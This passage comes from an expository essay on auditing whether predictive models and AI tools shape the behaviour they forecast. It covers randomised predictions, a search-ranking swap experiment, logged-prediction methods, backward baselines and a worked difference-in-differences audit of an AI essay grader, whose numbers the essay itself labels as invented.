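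A fall in accuracy isn't a reliable warning either, since a model that prompts helpful care can make its own forecasts wrong. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that, in their setting, if a model's forecasts match the observed rates both before and after a hospital starts using it, then using it has changed no outcomes. If the forecasts stop matching after launch, the model may have changed outcomes, although a new drug introduced in the same month could also be the cause. Retraining removes this evidence by fitting the model to the new outcomes, so an auditor needs the original version.

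### Changing the output at random

The most direct test is to change a model's output and see whether people then behave differently. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) describes the simplest version, in which an organisation tosses a coin to decide which of two predictions each case receives, then compares the outcomes. Without random assignment, the comparison would mislead, because borrowers with unfavourable forecasts default more often than those with favourable ones whenever the forecasts are at all accurate, even if nobody sees them.

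Let α₀ and α₁ be the shares of cases in which the event happens under each prediction. With a standard significance test at the 5% level, Gower-Winter and Krempl estimate that each group needs at least

N = 3.841 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

cases. If 10% of borrowers miss a payment after one prediction and 20% after the other, N is about 98. If the shares are 10% and 12%, it is about 1,880. Even these numbers are optimistic. They put the expected result exactly on the edge of significance, so a real test of that size would miss the effect about half the time. To catch it four times out of five, an organisation would need roughly twice as many cases.

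Some effects are too small to find in practice. Gower-Winter and Krempl studied data from the fashion website ZOZOTOWN, which had randomly placed some clothing recommendations on the left, centre or right of the page. Position had a statistically significant effect on clicks in the men's data but not in the women's. The men's effect was so small that it showed up in only 52% of random samples of 100,000 cases.

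Randomising also has drawbacks. A bank can hardly hand out random credit ratings, and a mortgage lender would have to wait years for the results. An average can hide effects too. If a gloomy forecast makes half the students work harder and the other half give up, the pass rate may not change.

Conventions are also hard to test because what happens to one person depends on what the model told the others, as with the drivers in the navigation example from Kehrenberg and colleagues. Suppose half the members of a dining club, chosen at random, have a chatbot that recommends bringing wine. The other half see the bottles on the table and start bringing wine too. The experiment then shows no difference between the halves, although the whole club has changed. To avoid this, researchers would have to randomise whole clubs instead of members, which takes far more people.

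### Performative power and the search experiment

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of how much a firm could change people's behaviour by changing its algorithm. Write z(u) for what person u does now and z_f(u) for what she would do if the firm made the change f. Performative power is

P = the largest value, over all the changes f the firm could make, of the average distance between z(u) and z_f(u)

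Nobody can test every possible change, but the effect measured in a single experiment gives a lower limit on P. In a simple theoretical model, Hardt and colleagues found that a monopoly has the most performative power and that competition reduces it. For example, a guest who can easily book elsewhere has less reason to hurry.

In *An Engine Not a Camera*, named after MacKenzie's book, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured this power for search engines without the companies' help. They recruited 85 people to install a browser extension that rearranged some pages of search results before the user saw them. For each search, it randomly left the page alone, swapped two results, or hid advertisements and shopping boxes. This took about 40 milliseconds, too short a delay to notice. Between September 2023 and January 2024, the extension recorded 56,971 clicks, of which 45,625 were usable,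 nearly all on Google.

Google's first result received 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when the extension swapped it with the second. Swapping it with the third lowered its share by 27 percentage points, a loss of well over half its clicks. On pages where Google normally showed a shopping box, a lower place combined with advertisements and boxes reduced its clicks by 66%.

When the extension randomly swapped Google's results, whichever result stood first got the most clicks. If a search engine's ranking were judged by clicks alone, almost any ranking would therefore appear to be supported. Google's order wasn't arbitrary, though, since its own first choice drew more clicks in the top place than the second or third result did when moved there. Ordinary click records mix a page's appeal with the advantage of its position, and the random swaps separated the two.

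Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show how to use such a figure to estimate a platform's influence on a whole business. Suppose 80% of a shopping site's search traffic comes through Google, and 70% of that arrives while the site ranks first or second. If the average loss from a demotion is 80% of the 66% loss at the top, Google can influence 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, or about 30%, of the site's search traffic.

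The volunteers were people the researchers trusted and had contacted personally, so they may not be typical. The analysis also assumes that a swap in one search doesn't affect the next. If Google demoted good results permanently, people might learn to scroll further or use another search engine. Larger changes are hard to test because users notice worse results. An earlier experiment on Bing, part of the European Commission's case against Google, had to stop after a week for that reason. Clicking on the top link also isn't a norm, because nobody expects it of anyone. High performative power is therefore evidence that a model can change behaviour, but not that anyone enforces the result.

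### Using logged predictions

When nobody can run an experiment, old records may be enough to show whether a model's predictions affect the outcomes. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) gives some conditions under which they are enough. The method is to fit a second model that predicts each person's outcome from their features and the first model's prediction about them. This requires a log of the first model's predictions, which few datasets contain.

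A log of predictions and outcomes isn't enough to show whether a model is setting the norm it measures. Suppose a food delivery takes 4 minutes per kilometre plus half the time the app predicts, because riders use the time they have. The app predicts 8 minutes per kilometre. A 5-kilometre trip then takes 20 + 20 = 40 minutes, exactly as predicted. The records would look the same if trips took 8 minutes per kilometre and riders ignored the app. Collecting more trips doesn't help, because every 5-kilometre trip comes with the same prediction.

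Random variation in the predictions solves this. If the app adds or subtracts a few minutes by chance, trips of the same length get different predictions, and comparing them shows that each extra predicted minute adds half a minute to the trip. In simulations by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, even a little noise was enough when there was plenty of data. The result is reliable only within the range of predictions the app made.

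Without randomness, an analyst can still look for the model's influence because its formula is often more complicated than the process it predicts. Suppose the app's predictions curve upwards for long trips only because of its formula, while the underlying travel time rises in a straight line. If actual delivery times show the same curve, the riders must be responding to the app. But the analyst has to know that the underlying line is straight, and this kind of knowledge is rarely obvious in social life.

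Predictions that come in steps help in a similar way. If the app rounds to the nearest ten minutes, its prediction jumps at certain distances while distance increases smoothly, so a jump in actual delivery times at those points reveals the app's influence. To draw conclusions about other distances, the analyst must assume that the effects of distance and prediction add together.

All these arguments assume that predictions change outcomes but not the features that go into the model. That assumption fails when, for example, a borrower opens a credit card to raise her score.

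Perdomo and colleagues studied Wisconsin's early warning system for school dropout, a real application that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mention. If the system worked, some of its warnings would turn out wrong, because pupils with a high predicted risk would get help and graduate. *Is Your Model Predicting the Past?* (Hardt and Kim, 2022) reports that the study found the predictions accurate but of little use for helping individual pupils. The predictions relied mainly on pupils' surroundings, such as the share of a school's pupils who qualified for free or cheaper lunches.

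### Whether a model restates the past

Hardt and Kim propose simple checks for this, which they call backward baselines. An auditor picks background variables, which are facts settled before a person could do much about them, such as birthplace or parents' education, and predicts the outcome from those alone. If the full model predicts hardly any better, it adds little beyond the person's background.

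She can also use the background variables to predict the model's scores instead of the outcome. This requires no outcome data, so it works when outcomes are secret, years away or already influenced by the model. If the model is well calibrated, the average squared distance between people's scores and their background group's average score equals the reduction in squared error from using the model instead of the group average. Suppose that in one group the model gives half the people a 50% chance of repaying and the other half 70%. Every score is 0.1 from the group average of 0.6, so the model lowers the squared error by 0.01, from 0.24 to 0.23.

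In a survey of 28,512 Americans, Hardt and Kim found that demographic facts predicted medical spending almost as well as all the available information did. The number of prior convictions alone was as predictive as COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The method's main weakness is the choice of background variables, as the second result shows. A past conviction is fixed by the time of the prediction, but it usually depends partly on what the person did. Hardt and Kim accept that the choice is debatable and not purely technical.

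A backward baseline can show whether people are able to meet a standard based on a model. If an applicant's background almost fixes her score, a cutoff on that score is largely a cutoff on background, and she can do little to meet it. The check can't detect the model's influence, because a model that merely repeats last century's harvest terms would fail even if no one had ever used it.

### Breaks at thresholds

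The studies of mortgage defaults at a credit score of 620 and of Facebook's deletions compared cases on either side of a cutoff. To use this method, researchers need the exact scores, the cutoff and data on later behaviour. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner suggest also applying it to rankings, since a platform that gives two items almost equal scores still has to put one first.

The comparison is unreliable if people can place themselves just above the cutoff, as borrowers do when they wait to apply until their score reaches 620, or if the organisation changes something else at the same score. It also provides little information about people far from the cutoff.

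A more basic problem is that a successful rule may leave no break to find. If every guest hurries to arrive within 25 minutes, nobody arrives later to compare them with. If the limit has made everyone more careful, people on both sides of it have changed together, and only a comparison with how people behave without the limit would reveal this.

### Estimating the world without the model

The simplest such comparison extends the trend from before the model arrived, as Kobak and colleagues did with words in biomedical abstracts. It requires a long earlier record and fails if something else changed when the model arrived. The podcast study of "delve" instead used synthetic control, with a weighted mixture of other words as its baseline. The series in the baseline must be free of the model's influence, and such series are getting harder to find because so many people use chatbots.

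Staggered adoption offers another baseline. If some universities introduce an AI grader this year and others next year, researchers can subtract this year's change in essay similarity at the universities still waiting from the change at those that have the grader. But the early adopters may differ from the others. A university may buy a grader because its essays were already becoming more alike, in which case the trend would have continued without it. Researchers can check whether the two groups followed parallel trends beforehand, though that doesn't guarantee that they would have continued to.

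Liapis and Panagopoulos point out a case that no baseline can detect. If a council's clerks start using a model for routine letters and it writes the same phrases they would have written, the letters don't change, but the practice now depends on the model. To detect this, an investigator needs to know where each letter came from.

### A ladder from words to concepts

Liapis and Panagopoulos rank the evidence for effects on language. Changes ranked higher matter more for what people mean and are harder to prove.

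| Level | Example of a change | Evidence so far | What would count against a model's influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | More abstracts contain "delve" | Substantial for academic, institutional and spoken English | The same rise where few people use models |
| Phrases and the structure of a genre | Abstracts make the same points in the same order | Emerging | Texts grow alike only when people write with a model |
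| Framings and arguments | Essays on a policy use fewer kinds of argument | Experiments, mostly within one session | The effect fades and doesn't return in unaided writing |
| Concepts and distinctions | A ministry changes what it counts as poverty | None yet | Definitions stay the same despite heavy use of models |

The third row may be slightly too cautious about opinions, because a small part of one AI's persuasive effect lasted five to ten months, though that AI was told to persuade.

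A change's height on the ladder doesn't measure how strictly it is enforced. A journal can ban a single word, such as "delve", while a concept can drift for years without anyone being corrected. Liapis and Panagopoulos therefore treat correction, expectation and codification as separate signs that can occur at any level, and report no systematic evidence for them so far. They suggest collecting dated versions of style guides and marking rubrics, because a phrase that was in a rubric before any model produced it can't have been put there by a model.

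### Direct signs of hardening

An organisation can also measure flexibility directly. The spread of behaviour is the easiest sign to collect but also the easiest to misread, because a practice can become uniform without becoming a rule. It is best to check the extremes as well as the standard deviation, because a warehouse that has dismissed its slowest 5% of workers might still have the same average pace and nearly the same spread as before.

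The rate of granted exceptions can mislead unless it is reported with the number of requests and the number granted. Suppose a restaurant used to receive 100 requests a month to hold a table and granted 30. After it installs the software, many guests assume there is no point in asking, so it receives only 40 requests a month and grants 20. The rate has risen from 30% to 50%, but a third fewer guests get an exception. Records of requests also leave out exceptions that staff used to make without being asked.

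Staff override the software when they depart from its recommendation. A low override rate may mean that the software is good, that staff are too busy to check it, or that they fear blame if they disagree and turn out to be wrong. To tell these apart, an auditor can give staff a random sample of cases without the recommendation. If their decisions differ from the software's in 20% of these cases, but they override only 2% of the recommendations they see, the software is suppressing most of their disagreement. This test doesn't show whether the staff's own decisions would have been better.

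The auditor measures the speed of revision as the time between a change in circumstances and the change in the standard, such as the months between the trains slowing down and the restaurant extending its limit. The calculation must include standards that nobody has revised yet, because averaging only the completed revisions would make an organisation that never revises its worst rules look quick. The auditor also has to decide whether a change in circumstances was large enough to call for a revision, and the organisation may disagree.

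### An audit of an AI grader

Suppose a university has 40 courses, and teachers mark all the essays in the first year. In the second year, the university picks 20 of the courses by lottery and has an AI grader mark their essays. The numbers in this example are invented.

Outside readers, who don't know the course, the year or the mark, sort the essays by structure. The auditor measures variety as the chance that two essays from the same course have different structures, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of each structure. If half the essays in a course put the claim first, 30% go from problem to solution and 20% tell a story, variety is 1 − (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 0.62. The readers also rate each essay's quality so that the auditor can compare the marks of unusual and ordinary essays of equal quality.

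| Measure | AI-graded courses, year 1 → year 2 | Other courses, year 1 → year 2 | Difference between the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of structures | 0.70 → 0.58 | 0.68 → 0.65 | −0.09 |
| Marks of unusual essays, relative to ordinary ones of equal quality (out of 100) | −2 → −7 | −2 → −3 | −4 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 30% → 17% | 29% → 26% | −10 points |

The first difference is

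(0.58 − 0.70) − (0.65 − 0.68) = −0.12 + 0.03 = −0.09

A quarter of the 0.12 fall in the AI-graded courses also occurred in courses without AI grading, perhaps because students in both were using chatbots. A university that looked only at the AI-graded courses would have blamed the grader for the whole fall.

The lottery assigned courses, not individual essays, so the sample size is 40 even with thousands of essays. If changes in variety have a standard deviation of 0.10 across courses, the standard error of the difference is 0.10 × √(1/20 + 1/20), or about 0.03, and the 95% interval runs from about −0.15 to −0.03. If changes in the marks gap have a standard deviation of 5 points, the 95% interval for the difference in those changes runs from about −7 to −1. Both intervals exclude zero, but the true effects could be much smaller than the estimates.

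On these figures, unusual essays lose marks, students write fewer of them and appeals succeed less often. Several other explanations remain.

The students who still write unusual essays in the second year may differ from those who wrote them in the first, and may make mistakes that the outside readers miss. To check this, the auditor can have the grader and the teachers mark the same batch of first-year essays. If the grader still gives the unusual ones lower marks than the teachers do, the difference isn't due to who wrote them.

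The university may have written a stricter rubric for the grader. If so, teachers using that rubric might have marked just as harshly, and the rubric could explain the whole effect. A third group of courses, with the new rubric and human markers, would show whether it does.

Students may also write more conventionally just because they have heard that a machine will mark their work. If variety falls in the first essay of the year, before anyone has received a mark, students are responding to the announcement. If it falls only afterwards, they are more likely to be responding to the marks. A stronger test would use two versions of the grader, one of which penalizes unusual structures less, and assign them at random. Any difference in what students write would then have to come from the grader's output.

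The comparison may understate the AI grader's effect, because most students take courses in both groups. A student who learns a safe structure for the AI grader may also use it for her other teachers, so the grader could have caused part of the 0.03 fall in the other courses.

### What an outside auditor needs

The tests an auditor can run depend on what she has access to. If she has only scores and background facts, she can check whether the scores reproduce past patterns. If users agree, she can rearrange their search results without the company's permission. This needn't invade anyone's privacy, since the browser extension recorded the position of each clicked result but not the search terms or the sites people visited.

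To audit the grader, she would need the university's cooperation. She would have to see the essays with names removed, every mark the grader proposed, each student's final mark, and the reason for any change. She would also need the dates of every new version of the grader or the rubric, a copy of the original version, and permission to submit test essays.

The university would also have to keep its records from before the launch and let the auditor help plan the rollout. If it switches all 40 courses to the grader in the same week, no courses are left for comparison. The auditor could use trends or other universities instead, but it would then be much harder to tell how much of the −0.12 in the table came from the grader and how much from everything else that happened that year.
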